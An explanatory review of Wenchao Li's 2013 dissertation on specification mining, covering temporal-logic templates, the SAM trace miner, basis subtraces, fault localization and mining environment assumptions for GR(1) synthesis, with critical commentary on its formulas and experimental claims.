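# Wenchao Li's doctoral work on mining formal specifications

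## What specification mining is and what the dissertation set out to show

Specification mining automatically infers likely formal specifications from evidence about a system, most often from recordings of its behavior. A formal specification describes what a system must do in a language precise enough for a computer to check. Engineers of processors, protocols and controllers need these specifications but find them hard to write. Wenchao Li's *Specification Mining* (2013), a doctoral dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, presents several ways to automate much of the writing. Sanjit Seshia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, supervised the dissertation.

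Formal specifications have two main uses. In verification, a tool compares an existing design with the specification and reports behaviour that violates it. In synthesis, a tool constructs a design from the specification alone. Both depend on the specification being right. A verifier finds only bugs that violate the specification, and a synthesis tool builds the specification's mistakes into the design. Li cites an estimate that verification and validation account for 60 to 70 percent of the cost of developing a processor or a system on a chip.

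Li's opening example is an elevator whose door should stay closed until the car reaches the target floor. As a formula:

G (elevator moves → (door closed U reaches target floor))

Here G means "always" and U means "until". At every step, if the elevator is moving, the door must stay closed until the car arrives. Even this short formula differs from the English sentence in two ways. U requires the car to arrive eventually, so an elevator that stalls between floors with its door shut violates the formula. The door also has to be closed only before the step of arrival, so the formula permits an open door at that step, even if the car is still moving.

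It is harder to say how often engineers get such formulas wrong than the dissertation suggests. In chapter 1, Li cites a report from IBM's laboratory in Haifa for the claim that roughly 30% of formulas were wrong during the first formal verification runs of a new hardware design. In chapter 7, Li cites the same report for the claim that 20% of formulas were trivially valid in such runs. The second figure is the one to use. In the report, a 1997 conference paper, Ilan Beer and colleagues wrote that typically 20% of specifications pass *vacuously*, meaning that some part of the formula makes no difference to the result. For example, "Every request gets an answer" passes vacuously on a circuit where no request ever occurs. Beer and colleagues held that a vacuous pass always points to a real problem. But even the 20% figure doesn't measure how many formulas were badly written, because the problem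 can also lie in the design or in the model of its surroundings.

### Traces and temporal logic

A trace is a record of the values of a system's signals at each time step. In a digital circuit, each step is a clock tick, and the full state at a tick consists of the inputs, outputs and contents of the memory elements. Engineers usually record only some of these. A subtrace is a fixed-length window of a trace.

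The elevator rule constrains how signals change over many steps, which a check on a single state cannot do. Li writes such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 and which later entered an industry standard for hardware properties. It adds four operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

| Formula | Name | Holds at a step when |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next | p holds at the following step |
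| F p | eventually | p holds now or at some later step |
| G p | always | p holds now and at every later step |
| p U q | until | q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step from now until just before it |

Only X and U are basic. F p is short for "true U p", and G p for "not F not p".

LTL properties usually fall into two kinds. A safety property requires that nothing bad happens, and a finite trace is enough to show a violation, such as two trains being on the same track at step 40. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Only an infinite trace can show a violation, in practice one in which some behaviour repeats forever without the good thing happening. The elevator rule has elements of both, since a door opening early violates it in finite time, but a car never arriving violates it only on an infinite trace.

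This is a difficulty for mining because recordings are finite. No finite recording can refute G (p → F q), since the missing q might still come after the recording stops. A program that discards only the rules its recordings refute would keep every rule of this form.

### Filling in a template

A template is a formula with blanks, such as G (a → X b), which means that whenever a occurs, b occurs at the next step. The mining program fills the blanks with actual signals. Li defines its task as finding every assignment of distinct signals to the blanks for which the evidence satisfies the resulting formula. Li deliberately leaves "evidence" and "satisfies" open. In the simplest case, the evidence is one trace, and the test is a monitor, a small automaton that reads the trace and raises an error as soon as the formula fails. The monitor for G (a → X b) needs to store only whether a occurred at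 the previous step. If it did and b is absent now, the monitor raises an error.

Li's example is a trace of five events:

reset, req, reset, req, grant

Filling the two blanks with two of the three event names gives six candidates. G (reset → X req) holds because a req follows each of the two resets, and Li reports this rule. G (reset → X grant) fails at the second step, and G (req → X grant) fails at the third. G (req → X reset) holds once and then fails because a grant follows the last req.

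That leaves G (grant → X req) and G (grant → X reset), which Li does not mention. The monitor raises no error for either, because the only grant is the last event of the trace and nothing follows it to contradict them. Half of the candidates therefore survive, two of them only because the trace ended, which is similar to the vacuous passes at IBM. A longer trace would eliminate at least one of the two. With thousands of signals, though, some rules of this sort will always remain, and somebody has to rank or inspect the output.

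### The two-port arbiter

Li's running example is an arbiter, a circuit that shares one resource between two users. It has two request signals, r0 and r1, and two grant signals, g0 and g1. It grants a lone request in the same cycle. When both channels request at the same time, a stored bit determines which has priority, and priority passes to the other channel after each grant. In Li's sample trace, channel 0 receives a grant at cycle 2. At cycle 3, both channels have active requests, and channel 1 receives the grant. Channel 0 keeps its request active and receives its grant at cycle 4.

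A correct arbiter satisfies three properties:

- Every request eventually gets a grant: G (ri → F gi).
- Turns alternate: G ((gi ∧ X rj) → X gj), where i and j are different channels. If one channel has just had a grant and the other asks at the next step, the other gets it.
- The two grants never coincide: G ¬(g0 ∧ g1).

The first is a liveness property and the other two are safety properties. Li adds in a footnote that F can be replaced by X in the first, which would mean that the grant always comes exactly one cycle after the request. This is a mistake, because a lone request gets its grant at once, and if the user then withdraws it, no grant comes in the next cycle. The correct stronger version is G (ri → (gi ∨ X gi)), which means that the grant comes in the same cycle or the next one.

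Even this holds only if the users behave. Suppose both channels ask, channel 1 wins, and channel 0 gives up and never asks again. Its request has then gone without a grant forever, through no fault of the circuit. Li assumes surroundings that keep a request up until the grant arrives, and writes the assumption as a formula of its own:

G (rise(r0) ∧ ¬rise(g0) → X (r0 U rise(g0)))

where rise(p) means that p is false now and true at the next step. This is a rule about the users, but they leave their mark on the same trace as the arbiter does, and a miner that reads the trace cannot tell by itself whose habit it has found.

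The arbiter also shows how a mined rule can be false. If the two requests never coincide during a recording, every request on channel 0 gets an immediate grant, and the trace supports G (r0 → g0). The rule fails the first time both channels request in the same cycle and channel 1 wins. Li accepts that the quality of mined rules depends on how representative the traces are, and holds that an engineer must validate a mined rule before anyone uses it as a target for verification.

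### Where the idea came from

Li traces the automatic generation of specifications back to 1974. Program verifiers then needed a complete logical statement about every loop. In *The synthesis of loop predicates*, Wegbreit called writing these statements tedious and error prone and proposed deriving them mechanically. One group of methods worked outwards from boundary conditions and partly written assertions, while the other evaluated the program under a simplified interpretation. Neither depended on recordings of the program in use.

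*The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes Daikon, a tool that predates the name "specification mining". Daikon reports properties that hold at particular points of a program, for example that a variable is never zero, stays within a range or is a linear function of another. These properties describe a single moment, not the order of events.

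Ammons, Bodík and Larus introduced the name "specification mining" in *Mining Specifications* (2002). They wanted to find the rules that programs must follow when they call a library. A server program, for instance, must create a socket, bind it, listen, accept connections and finally close it. They assumed that common behaviour is often correct, so a miner could learn the right protocol even from programs with bugs.

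Ammons and colleagues acknowledged that this assumption can guarantee little. In its most ambitious form, the task is to take an unlabelled set of traces, some of them possibly faulty, and find a state machine that generates exactly the correct ones. No algorithm can do this, because any set of traces is an admissible sample whatever the correct behaviour is. Removing the faulty traces is not enough either, by a 1967 theorem of E Mark Gold. Any finite set of examples from an infinite language also fits some finite language, and correct examples alone give the learner no reason to prefer one over the other. Ammons and colleagues therefore took a probabilistic approach, in which their tool learns a state machine with weighted transitions and then removes the rarely used ones. Its learning algorithm has no guarantee of accuracy but gave compact results in practice.

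Their main experiment challenged the assumption, because common behaviour became a usable guide only after an expert had vetted some of the traces. The researchers tried to mine a documented rule of the X11 windowing system, which requires a program that claims ownership of the current selection, as in cut and paste, to supply a timestamp from the event that triggered the claim. Several of the traces broke the rule, and the miner failed to find it when trained on all the programs. An expert had to vet the early traces by hand. The mined rule could then screen later ones, which saved the expert from inspecting 4 of the 16 traces. The final specification closely matched the documented rule, and two of the five programs that violated it had real bugs.

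Li's basic template test eliminates a candidate if one step in one trace contradicts it, so a single fault in a recording can remove a true rule. Yang, Evans and colleagues (2006) had already addressed imperfect traces in software with *Perracotta*, a tool that looks for small patterns, such as strict alternation between two events (lock, unlock, lock, unlock). According to the University of Virginia, it inferred 56 interesting properties in its Windows experiments, and checking the code against them exposed many previously undetected bugs. Javert, a tool from 2008, added a second pattern, in which a program acquires a resource, uses it any number of times and releases it. It also used inference rules to combine small patterns into larger ones. Li names both tools as inspirations.

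Most of this work concerned software. Many existing miners for circuits found simple facts, such as two events a fixed number of cycles apart, or patterns within a short window. Li wanted rules that could span thousands of cycles, and he preferred many small rules to one large state machine. Learning a single machine from traces is NP-hard, which in practice means that the time needed can grow very quickly with the size of the problem. The resulting machine can also be as large as the design and no easier to read.

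### The thesis and the people behind it

Ten years before Li, Ammons (2003) argued in *Strauss* that automatic tools can watch how programs use an interface and learn the formal rules that all its users must obey. Li's thesis is wider. The examples can show the behaviour of a design's environment as well as that of the design, and the mined rules should do some of the engineer's tedious work, such as locating a bug or supplying an assumption missing from a specification. Li is also more careful, treating the mined rules as only *likely* specifications. Even unconfirmed rules can help locate a bug, because Li compares rules mined from correct and faulty traces, and a difference between them can point to the fault.

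The dissertation has two parts, one on circuits and the other on synthesis, and nearly all of it is joint work. Some of the ideas go back to the summer of 2008, when Li interned with Alessandro Forin at Microsoft Research.

| Part | Subject | Li's co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| I | Temporal rules from circuit traces | Alessandro Forin, Sanjit Seshia |
| I | Basis subtraces: short patterns that can be overlaid to rebuild every observed subtrace | Sanjit Seshia |
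| I | CrowdMine, a game in which players spot patterns in traces drawn as images | Somesh Jha, Sanjit Seshia |
| II | Missing assumptions about the environment | Lili Dworkin, Sanjit Seshia |
| II | Controllers that hand over to a human operator | Dorsa Sadigh, S. Shankar Sastry, Sanjit Seshia |
| II | Formal rules from requirements written in English | Shalini Ghosh, Daniel Elenius, Natarajan Shankar, Patrick Lincoln, Wilfried Steiner |

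Li also credits some of the ideas to others. Seshia thought of treating a trace as a sequence of images. The work on English requirements was part of a larger project, ARSENAL, which Ghosh led. Ghosh also came up with the method for using type rules to turn a sentence into a formula, and Elenius was the project's main software architect.

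## Inferring rules from the recorded behaviour of circuits

Trying every pair of signals in a template is easy with a trace of five events but much harder with a processor, which has thousands of signals and whose simulation can run for millions of cycles. Li's main tool for traces of that size is SAM (Scalable Assertion Miner), which Li, Forin and Seshia (2010) presented in *Scalable specification mining for verification and diagnosis*. "Assertion" is hardware engineers' term for a formal rule that a design must satisfy. SAM first discards most of the trace, then tests only small rules about two events and builds larger rules from those that pass.

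### How SAM reads a trace

SAM splits the recording by module, following the hierarchy in the circuit's source code, and then keeps only the changes in value, dropping cycles in which nothing changes. In the resulting *delta trace*, an event is a signal and its new value. SAM ignores the old value, so a two-bit signal produces the same event whether it goes from 00 to 10 or from 01 to 10.

Three templates do most of the work. Here δ(a) means "a changes":

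| Template | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating | (δ(a) δ(b))* | Changes of a and b take turns, starting with a |
| Until | G (δ(a) ∧ ¬δ(b) → X (a keeps its new value U δ(b))) | Once a has changed without b, it keeps its value until b changes |
| Eventually | G (δ(a) → X F δ(b)) | A change of b follows every change of a |

None of them counts cycles, so SAM can test them with the idle cycles removed.

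For each template, SAM builds a square table with a row and a column for each event in the module. The cell in row i and column j holds a monitor that tests the template with event i as a and event j as b. SAM then goes through the delta trace once. When an event occurs, only the monitors in its row and column change state, and SAM discards any that reach their error state. The busiest module in the experiments had 175 events, which makes 30,625 monitors per template. Handling each module separately keeps the tables far smaller, but it also means that SAM never tests rules linking signals in different modules.

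In Li's two-port arbiter example, the candidate Until rule is that when request r0 rises without a grant, it stays up until grant g0 rises. The monitor leaves its starting state at cycle 3, when r0 rises but the arbiter grants channel 1, and returns at cycle 4, when the arbiter grants channel 0. No error occurs, so SAM reports the rule. Li calls it a likely and real specification of the arbiter, although it describes the arbiter's users.

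The Eventually template is the weak one because no finite recording can refute it, and Li notes that it holds for almost any pair of signals. SAM therefore lets the user require that the pattern be complete when the recording ends, or that b follow a within a chosen number of cycles. SAM stores the time of each event, so it can check the cycle limit without reading the recording again.

Merging and chaining come last. If a and b always change in the same cycles and c follows each of them, SAM replaces the two rules with one about "a and b". Chaining joins rules end to end. From three Alternating rules over a, b and c, SAM concludes that the three events occur in the order a, b, c, over and over. For two Eventually rules, "b follows a" and "c follows b", the dissertation gives this conclusion:

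G (δ(a) → X F (δ(b) → X F δ(c)))

As printed, the formula rules out almost no traces. The inner implication is true at any step where b does not change, so a trace in which b and c never change satisfies the formula. The inner implication should be an "and".

### Results on four circuits

Li tested SAM on a processor (eMIPS), a router that passes data between processors on one chip, and two interface circuits (I2C and CAN).

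| Circuit | Cycles recorded | Average delta trace | Compression | Rules found | Rules after merging | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eMIPS | 5,000,000 | 5,408 | 925× | 2,079 | 1,028 | 51 |
| Router | 230,000 | 12,420 | 19× | 120 | 74 | 13 |
| I2C | 1,600,000 | 20,904 | 77× | 389 | 308 | 9 |
| CAN | 26,000,000 | 36,100 | 720× | 3,272 | 1,356 | 71 |

The speed is impressive, especially on a netbook with 1 GB of memory. Li writes in his summary that delta traces are about 1,000 times shorter than the originals and that merging halves the number of rules. Both claims are roughly right for eMIPS and CAN but too generous for the other two circuits. Li also highlights that SAM found over 1,000 rules in under a minute for a design with more than 20,000 signals. SAM searched only some of those signals, because Li recorded only memory elements less than five bits wide to leave out the data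 passing through the chip.

Li examines the rules mined for one router module, which requests an output channel when a packet arrives. According to these rules, the request stays up until the buffer is empty, and the module then eventually returns to its initial state. This matches the actual state machine. Li does not report how many of the router's 74 rules a designer would accept, so the example shows that SAM can find sensible rules but not how often it does.

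### Locating a fault by comparing rules

Given a recording of a successful run and another of a run that crashed, SAM mines both and looks for *distinguishing patterns*, rules that hold in one recording and fail in the other. An error tends to break more rules as it spreads, so SAM ranks these patterns by the time of the first violation, and the top pattern gives both a module and a time.

Li intends the work for manufactured chips, where engineers can observe only some of the signals and often cannot reproduce a failure. The recordings do not have to be aligned in time, and SAM needs no model of how components fail.

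On the router, Li injected 31 faults of four kinds:

| Fault | Number | Right module | Within 15 cycles of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal stuck at one value | 5 | 5 | – |
| Wrong state transition | 3 | 3 | – |
| Wrong assignment | 7 | 4 (57%) | – |
| Transient error | 16 | 9 (56%) | 13 (81%) |

This version of the router has 14 modules, so a random guess would pick the right one about 7% of the time. Even the weaker results are well above that. Every fault broke at least one rule, and the rule did not have to mention the faulty signal. In one run, a transient error hit a bit of the module's status register. The error broke the rule that whenever the buffer's queue length changes to 2, the request signal later changes to 0.

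The three faults in eMIPS were harder to locate. The faulty module was always a top candidate, but on average six others tied with it, because signals computed directly from the faulty signal broke rules in their own modules at the same moment. Even so, someone debugging the chip would have only about seven modules to check instead of 278.

The experiments lack a control in which SAM compares two correct recordings. Some rules would probably differ there too, since a rare event that appears in only one recording is enough to break a rule. Li used the same test bench for the correct and faulty router runs, which reduces such accidental differences, but on a real chip the two runs might involve quite different programs.

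### Basis subtraces

SAM can find only rules that fit its templates. The method in Chapter 5 of the dissertation uses no templates. It cuts the trace into short windows (subtraces) and looks for a set of patterns, the *basis subtraces*, that can be overlaid to rebuild every window. A bit in the result is 1 if it is 1 in any of the patterns used.

Li's small example has two signals, both reading 1, 0, 1, 1 over four cycles. That gives three windows of two cycles each. Written as columns, with the two bits of the first cycle above the two bits of the second, they form a 4-by-3 matrix, which splits into two smaller ones:

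```
1 0 1     1 0
1 0 1  =  1 0  ∘  1 0 1
0 1 1     0 1     0 1 1
0 1 1     0 1
```

The columns of the middle matrix are the basis subtraces. The last matrix records which of them each window uses. The third window uses both, and the other two use one each.

There is always a trivial answer, which is to take the windows themselves as the basis, and this reveals nothing. Finding the smallest possible basis is NP-hard. Li instead sets a limit on how many patterns any one window may use, the *sparsity limit*, and prefers patterns that many windows share. To find them, the algorithm treats the matrix as a graph with a node for every row, a node for every column and a line for every 1. A *biclique* is a group of rows and a group of columns with every possible line between them. In terms of the trace, it is a pattern that all the windows in the group contain. The search goes roughly like this:

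1. Start with each window as a pattern of its own.
2. Take two patterns, keep the 1s they share, and find every window that contains those 1s.
3. Add the result to the basis, and count it against the sparsity limit of each of those windows.
4. When a window has only one use left, add the whole window to the basis and leave it out of further sharing.
5. Stop when the patterns account for every 1, or when no new pairs remain. Windows that are still incomplete go in whole.

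The result always respects the limit, but it need not be the best basis.

To locate a fault, the program tries to rebuild each window of the faulty recording in turn and reports the first one it cannot rebuild. It uses the smallest mismatch as an explanation. In one arbiter run, Li switched off grant g1 at cycle 97 while request r1 was on. The program found the right window and gave two explanations, that g1 should have been on or that r1 should have been off, but it could not choose between them.

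For the arbiter, Li built the basis from a single trace of 100 cycles, with windows of three cycles and a sparsity limit of 4. Every window in 100 new random traces could then be rebuilt from this basis. After one bit was flipped in each new trace, the program located 84 of the 100 errors.

The router test used 14 control signals, 1,000 cycles and windows of two cycles. One recording contained 93 distinct windows, which the algorithm turned into 189 patterns in a quarter of a second. When one bit was flipped in each of 99 further recordings, the program found the right window in 55. In the other 44 it rebuilt everything and reported nothing, so it never pointed to the wrong place. Li compared this with exact lookup, which stores the known windows and reports any new one. Exact lookup raised a false alarm on all 99 recordings before any bit had been flipped. This comparison is the best evidence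 for basis subtraces, because the program used them to accept as normal many windows that the first recording did not contain.

The basis describes the router poorly, though, because it has about twice as many entries as the list of windows it is supposed to explain. The word "sparse" is also misleading. Li chose a sparsity limit of 52 because it scored best on sharing, but a router window has only 28 bits (14 signals over two cycles). Each pattern in an overlay has to supply at least one 1 that the others do not, or it can be left out, so 28 patterns are always enough. The limit of 52 may have affected which patterns the search found, but it excludes nothing when the program rebuilds a window.

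Another weakness of overlaying is that it can add 1s but never forbid them, so the program catches surplus 1s less easily than missing ones. Suppose the basis can build a window with a lone grant on channel 0 and another with a lone grant on channel 1 in the same position. Overlaying the two produces a window in which both channels have a grant in the same cycle. A correct arbiter never does this, but the program would accept the window unless the sparsity limit prevented it.

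### The soundness theorem

Li proves that the program raises no false alarms if the windows are two cycles long and the recordings of the correct design include every possible initial state and every possible transition. Recordings that contain every transition also contain every two-cycle window the design can produce. The basis can rebuild all of these windows, so when the program reports one that the basis cannot rebuild, the correct design could not have produced it.

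It follows from the same proof, though the dissertation does not say so, that exact lookup is also sound under these conditions, since any window missing from a complete list of possible windows must be an error. Exact lookup would also catch every impossible window, while the basis accepts some that are overlays of possible ones. The simpler method is therefore better where the theorem applies. Basis subtraces are worth using only when the recordings are incomplete, a case the theorem does not cover.

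The first recording of the router cannot have contained every transition, because each of the 99 false alarms from exact lookup came from a correct recording with a two-cycle window that the first recording lacked. The theorem therefore does not explain the experimental finding that no wrong window was reported for the router.

### What the circuit does and what it should do

Li, Seshia and Jha (2012) tried another way to avoid templates in *CrowdMine*, an online game in which players look for a pattern common to three coloured images. The images represent four-cycle windows from the arbiter, and a program turns each pattern into a formula. In about a week, anonymous players made 283 successful attempts and found 165 different patterns. The three most popular were correct rules, such as no grant when there is no request, but all three concern a single cycle. Most of the others were not true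 of the arbiter. A second version of the game therefore added a model checker, a program that tests a formula against every possible behaviour of a design. When a player's rule fails, the counterexample appears as a new image and the player has to try again.

The model checker makes sure that a rule is true of the circuit, but the circuit may be wrong. This is the main objection to everything in this part of the dissertation, because engineers want to know what a design should do and mining shows only what it does. Li suggested using tests designed to reach more of a circuit, and *Coverage-Driven RTL Assertion Generation with Formal Exploration and Neuro-Symbolic Refinement* (2026) later treated mining as a repeated search for behaviour that earlier traces missed. This helps against rules that are true only of the recording, but if the fault is in the design, more recordings only make the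 faulty rule look more certain.

Rules inferred from a faulty circuit can describe the fault as correct behaviour. *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (2026) gives a simple example, in which a large language model writes the rules from a circuit's source code instead of from traces. The circuit is a one-bit adder that should carry a 1 whenever at least two of its three inputs are 1. Because of a coding error, it does so only when inputs A and B are both 1. A trace miner would find that rule in every recording of this adder, however long. The language model wrote 14 assertions from the faulty code, and only 5 of them were true of a correct adder, though some of the other 9 may be the model's own mistakes.

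The first of Li's two replies is that an engineer should validate the rules. This is sound advice, but it returns much of the work to the engineer, who would have 1,028 rules to read for eMIPS even after merging. Later tools have not removed this burden. In their survey *Automatic Assertion Mining in Assertion-Based Verification*, Heidari Iman, Di Natale and Morin-Allory (2026) still list excessive and redundant assertions among the field's main problems. In their tests, HARM, a more recent miner that also fills in templates, produced far more assertions than the other miners without necessarily covering more of a design's behaviour.

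Some newer work tries to infer the designers' intention from sources other than the circuit's recorded behaviour. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) designed *Spec2Assertion* to generate assertions from the written specification before the circuit's code exists, because rules based on faulty code can contradict what the designers meant. *AssertMiner* (2025) uses only the code's structure, to keep errors inside a module out of the rules. The benchmark *AssertLLM2* (2026) tests assertions on both a verified design and a faulty one. This is a stricter test than any in Li's experiments on mined rules, but it requires an already verified design.

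The other reply, fault localization, is the stronger of the two. When SAM compares a good run with a bad one, its rules only have to differ between the runs, not be correct, and Li points out that even the good run may come from the faulty design. But somebody still has to judge which run was good, and that judgement depends on the intended behaviour. Li assumes a check on the system as a whole, such as whether a program crashes, and the method works only if that check detects the fault. If the faulty adder gives wrong sums in both runs and only one of them crashes, the false rule about the carry holds in both recordings, and SAM finds no difference to report.

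## Finding missing assumptions about the environment

The second part of the dissertation mines assumptions from failed attempts to build a system automatically. Reactive synthesis builds a system that meets a temporal specification for all inputs that satisfy the stated environment assumptions. If an engineer has left out an assumption, such a system may not exist. Li, Dworkin and Seshia showed in *Mining Assumptions for Synthesis* (2011) how to use this failure to suggest the missing assumption. Li considers assumptions harder to get right than guarantees, because the environment is not part of the design and engineers seldom write down what they expect of it.

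### Synthesis as a game

Synthesis is a game between the environment and the system. At each step the environment sets the inputs, and the system then sets the outputs. The game goes on forever, and the system wins if the resulting infinite trace satisfies the specification. A specification is *realizable* if the system has a strategy that wins against every allowed sequence of inputs.

Satisfiability is weaker than realizability, because it requires only one trace that satisfies the specification. If x is an input, G x is satisfiable, since x may happen to stay true, but unrealizable because the system does not control x. An unsatisfiable specification, such as one that requires an output to be always true and also sometimes false, needs different guarantees. Li's method is for specifications that are satisfiable but unrealizable.

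For unrestricted LTL, the time needed for synthesis can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Li therefore uses Generalized Reactivity (1), or GR(1), a restricted class for which the time grows with the cube of the number of states in the game. That number can still be huge, since every extra signal doubles it. A GR(1) specification has the form "assumptions → guarantees", and each side may contain:

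- conditions on the initial state;
- transition rules G f, where f relates the signals at one step to those at the next (in an assumption, X may apply only to inputs);
- fairness conditions G F f, which mean that f holds infinitely often.

When a GR(1) specification is unrealizable, the environment has a winning strategy, called a *counterstrategy*. A synthesis tool can output it as a finite graph. Every infinite path through the graph is a way the game can go if the environment follows the counterstrategy, and each one violates the specification.

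### From a counterstrategy to an assumption

Li's smallest example has one input x and one output y. It assumes G F ¬x, so x must be false infinitely often, and it has two guarantees:

G (¬x → ¬y) and G F y

The environment wins by keeping x false forever. The first guarantee then forces y to be false at every step, which violates the second. Every path of this counterstrategy satisfies F G ¬x, meaning x eventually becomes false for good. Adding the negation of that formula, G F x, as an assumption rules out the counterstrategy and makes the specification realizable, since the system can copy x to y.

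Other formulas rule out the same counterstrategy. G x does, but it contradicts the existing assumption, so no environment could satisfy both and every system would meet the specification trivially. G (¬x → X x), which forbids x from being false twice in a row, also works and is consistent with the existing assumption, but it restricts the environment more than necessary.

The 2011 algorithm automates this reasoning:

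1. Check whether the specification is realizable, and stop if it is.
2. If not, compute a counterstrategy.
3. Fill templates with signals to get candidate assumptions, and use a model checker to find one whose negation holds on every path of the counterstrategy.
4. Reject the candidate if it contradicts the existing assumptions or a trace of desired behaviour that the user has supplied.
5. Add the candidate to the assumptions and return to step 1.

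The loop always ends, because there are only finitely many candidates, but it may end with the message that the templates are insufficient.

Some specifications need several rounds. Li, Dworkin and Seshia used an example with two inputs, request (r) and clear (c), and two outputs, grant (g) and valid (v). Alur, Moarref and Topcu, in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, reused it in 2013 with these guarantees:

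| Guarantee | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G (r → X F g) | A grant follows every request |
| G ((c ∨ g) → X ¬g) | No grant comes right after a clear or another grant |
| G (c → ¬v) | Valid is off during a clear |
| G F (g ∧ v) | A valid grant occurs infinitely often |

The environment wins by keeping c on forever, because v then stays off. The program of Alur and colleagues, which also works from counterstrategies, found a repair that consists of three assumptions:

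G F ¬r, G (¬c ∨ r) and G (¬r → X ¬c)

These assumptions work because r is off infinitely often, and whenever it is off, c is off at that step and at the next. The system can then issue a valid grant at the later step.

The guarantees can be met under a weaker assumption, however. A valid grant is possible whenever c is off for two steps in a row, so it would be enough to assume that this happens infinitely often, whatever r does. The mined assumptions also forbid every clear without a request, which is irrelevant to the problem. Neither Li's definition of GR(1) nor that of Alur and colleagues allows X inside a fairness condition, so neither miner could express the simpler assumption directly.

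The 2013 version uses five templates: G F a, G F (a ∨ b), G a, G (a ∨ b) and G (a → X b). It describes the search as version-space learning, Tom Mitchell's method, which orders hypotheses from the most general to the most specific and keeps those that fit the examples. Here the hypotheses are combinations of filled-in templates, and each counterstrategy is an example of behaviour that the assumptions must exclude. Li wants the most general hypothesis that excludes the counterstrategy, so that the environment keeps as much freedom as possible. To save time, though, the program tries single filled-in templates in random order. This shortcut isn't guaranteed to find the weakest suitable assumption, and in the one-input example it could return G (¬x → X x) instead of G F x.

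### Experiments

Li started with realizable specifications, removed one assumption at a time and ran the miner on what was left. The dissertation presents four cases. Two concern AMBA, an on-chip communication protocol, one concerns an IBM buffer that passes data from several senders to two receivers, and one concerns a robotic vehicle that has to reach a destination on a grid with moving obstacles.

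| Specification | Removed | Mined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMBA bus | G F HREADY | G F HREADY | Recovered |
| AMBA bus | G (HLOCK[0] → HBUSREQ[0]) | G F ¬HLOCK[0] | Replaced |
| IBM buffer | G F (BtoR_REQ0 ↔ RtoB_ACK0) | G F RtoB_ACK0 | Replaced |
| Robotic vehicle | G F (destination clear) | G F (destination clear) | Recovered |

Both recoveries took one iteration. According to Li's summary, the miner found the missing assumption in a majority of cases, but it did so in exactly half of the printed cases.

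In the second bus case, the original assumption is that a master requests locked access only when it also requests the bus. The replacement is only that the master does not request locked access forever. Li concedes that this may not be quite what a designer wants. The original fits the template G (a ∨ b), so the miner could have generated it but happened to generate the replacement instead.

The buffer's original assumption does not fit any of the templates. It is that the buffer's request to a receiver and the receiver's acknowledgement are infinitely often equal, both on or both off. The replacement is that the acknowledgement is on infinitely often. Li calls the replacement stronger, but taken alone, neither formula implies the other. If both signals stay off forever, only the original holds, and if the acknowledgement stays on forever without any request, only the replacement does.

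These tests are easier than real use. Each specification was known to work once one assumption was added, whereas a new specification may lack several or have mistakes in its guarantees. Li presents the miner as a recommendation system and leaves the choice of assumptions to the user, but reports no test of whether designers choose well.

In Chapter 10, Li applies the miner to 15 English requirements for the thermostat of an infant incubator, taken from a US Federal Aviation Administration handbook. A language parser and translation rules turned them into formulas, and the user had to state which signals were inputs. The specification was satisfiable but unrealizable, and the miner produced the assumption that Regulator Status and Regulator Init Timeout are never true together. In fact both can be true during initialization, when one requirement switches the thermostat to normal mode if the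 status is true and another switches it to failed mode if the timeout is true. Accepting the assumption would be dangerous in an incubator, because the specification would no longer constrain the thermostat once both signals were true. Li suggests that the user can instead treat it as a hint for correcting the requirements. The printed formulas contain another conflict, because nothing requires the lower desired temperature to be below the upper one. If the lower limit is 37 degrees and the upper 35, a reading of 36 requires the heat to be both on and off. Li reports that the single mined assumption made the specification realizable, so the manual encoding of temperatures as Boolean signals presumably excluded this case.

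### Weakest or readable

In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) had already derived assumptions directly from the game, without templates. They wanted to restrict the environment as little as possible. Their algorithm first forbids any environment move after which the system could not win even with the environment's help. It then picks some of the remaining moves and requires the environment to make each of them infinitely often if it gets the chance infinitely often. Finding the smallest set of such moves is NP-hard, so the algorithm looks for a set from which it cannot drop any move.

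There is not always a single weakest assumption. Chatterjee and colleagues give the example (out U in1) ∨ (¬out U in2), where the system controls only "out". The system can keep "out" on until in1 comes if in1 is sure to come, or keep it off until in2 comes if in2 is. Assuming only that one of the two will come is not enough, because the system has to choose at the first step without knowing which.

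Li objects that this method produces an automaton, which can be hard to understand even for a simple specification and does not translate directly into LTL. The weakest assumption may also not be what the designer intended. The readability objection is convincing because an engineer has to judge whether the assumption is true of the real environment. The drawback is that Li's miner can run out of templates before finding an assumption, while the method of Chatterjee and colleagues yields one for any satisfiable specification.

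### Winning by breaking the assumptions

A specification of the form "assumptions → guarantees" is true whenever the assumptions are false, so a system can meet it by making the environment break an assumption. Li's consistency check does not rule this out. It tests only whether some trace satisfies all the assumptions, and the system may still be able to prevent every such trace.

The one-input example shows the problem. Li's syntax allows outputs in fairness assumptions, and the counterstrategy forces y to stay false forever, so G F y is also a valid candidate. It is consistent with G F ¬x and passes the check. But it assumes what the system was supposed to guarantee, and a system that always keeps y false now meets the specification.

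Chatterjee and colleagues avoid this with the stricter condition that the environment can satisfy the assumption whatever the system does. Li's check is sufficient when all the assumptions mention only inputs, because the environment can follow one satisfying input sequence and ignore the outputs, but it can fail when an existing assumption links inputs to outputs. Suppose the buffer's specification also includes the assumption that a receiver never acknowledges a request the buffer has not made. The mined assumption G F RtoB_ACK0 mentions only an input, but the buffer can then make it false by never sending a request.

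A specification is called *non-well-separated* if it lets the system force the environment to break an assumption. Maoz and Ringert (2016) examined 79 specifications in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* and found the problem to be common. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) explains the test for it, which keeps the assumptions but replaces the guarantees with an impossible goal. The system can then win the game only by forcing the environment to break an assumption. Li could have added such a test to the loop, since it is an ordinary GR(1) computation.

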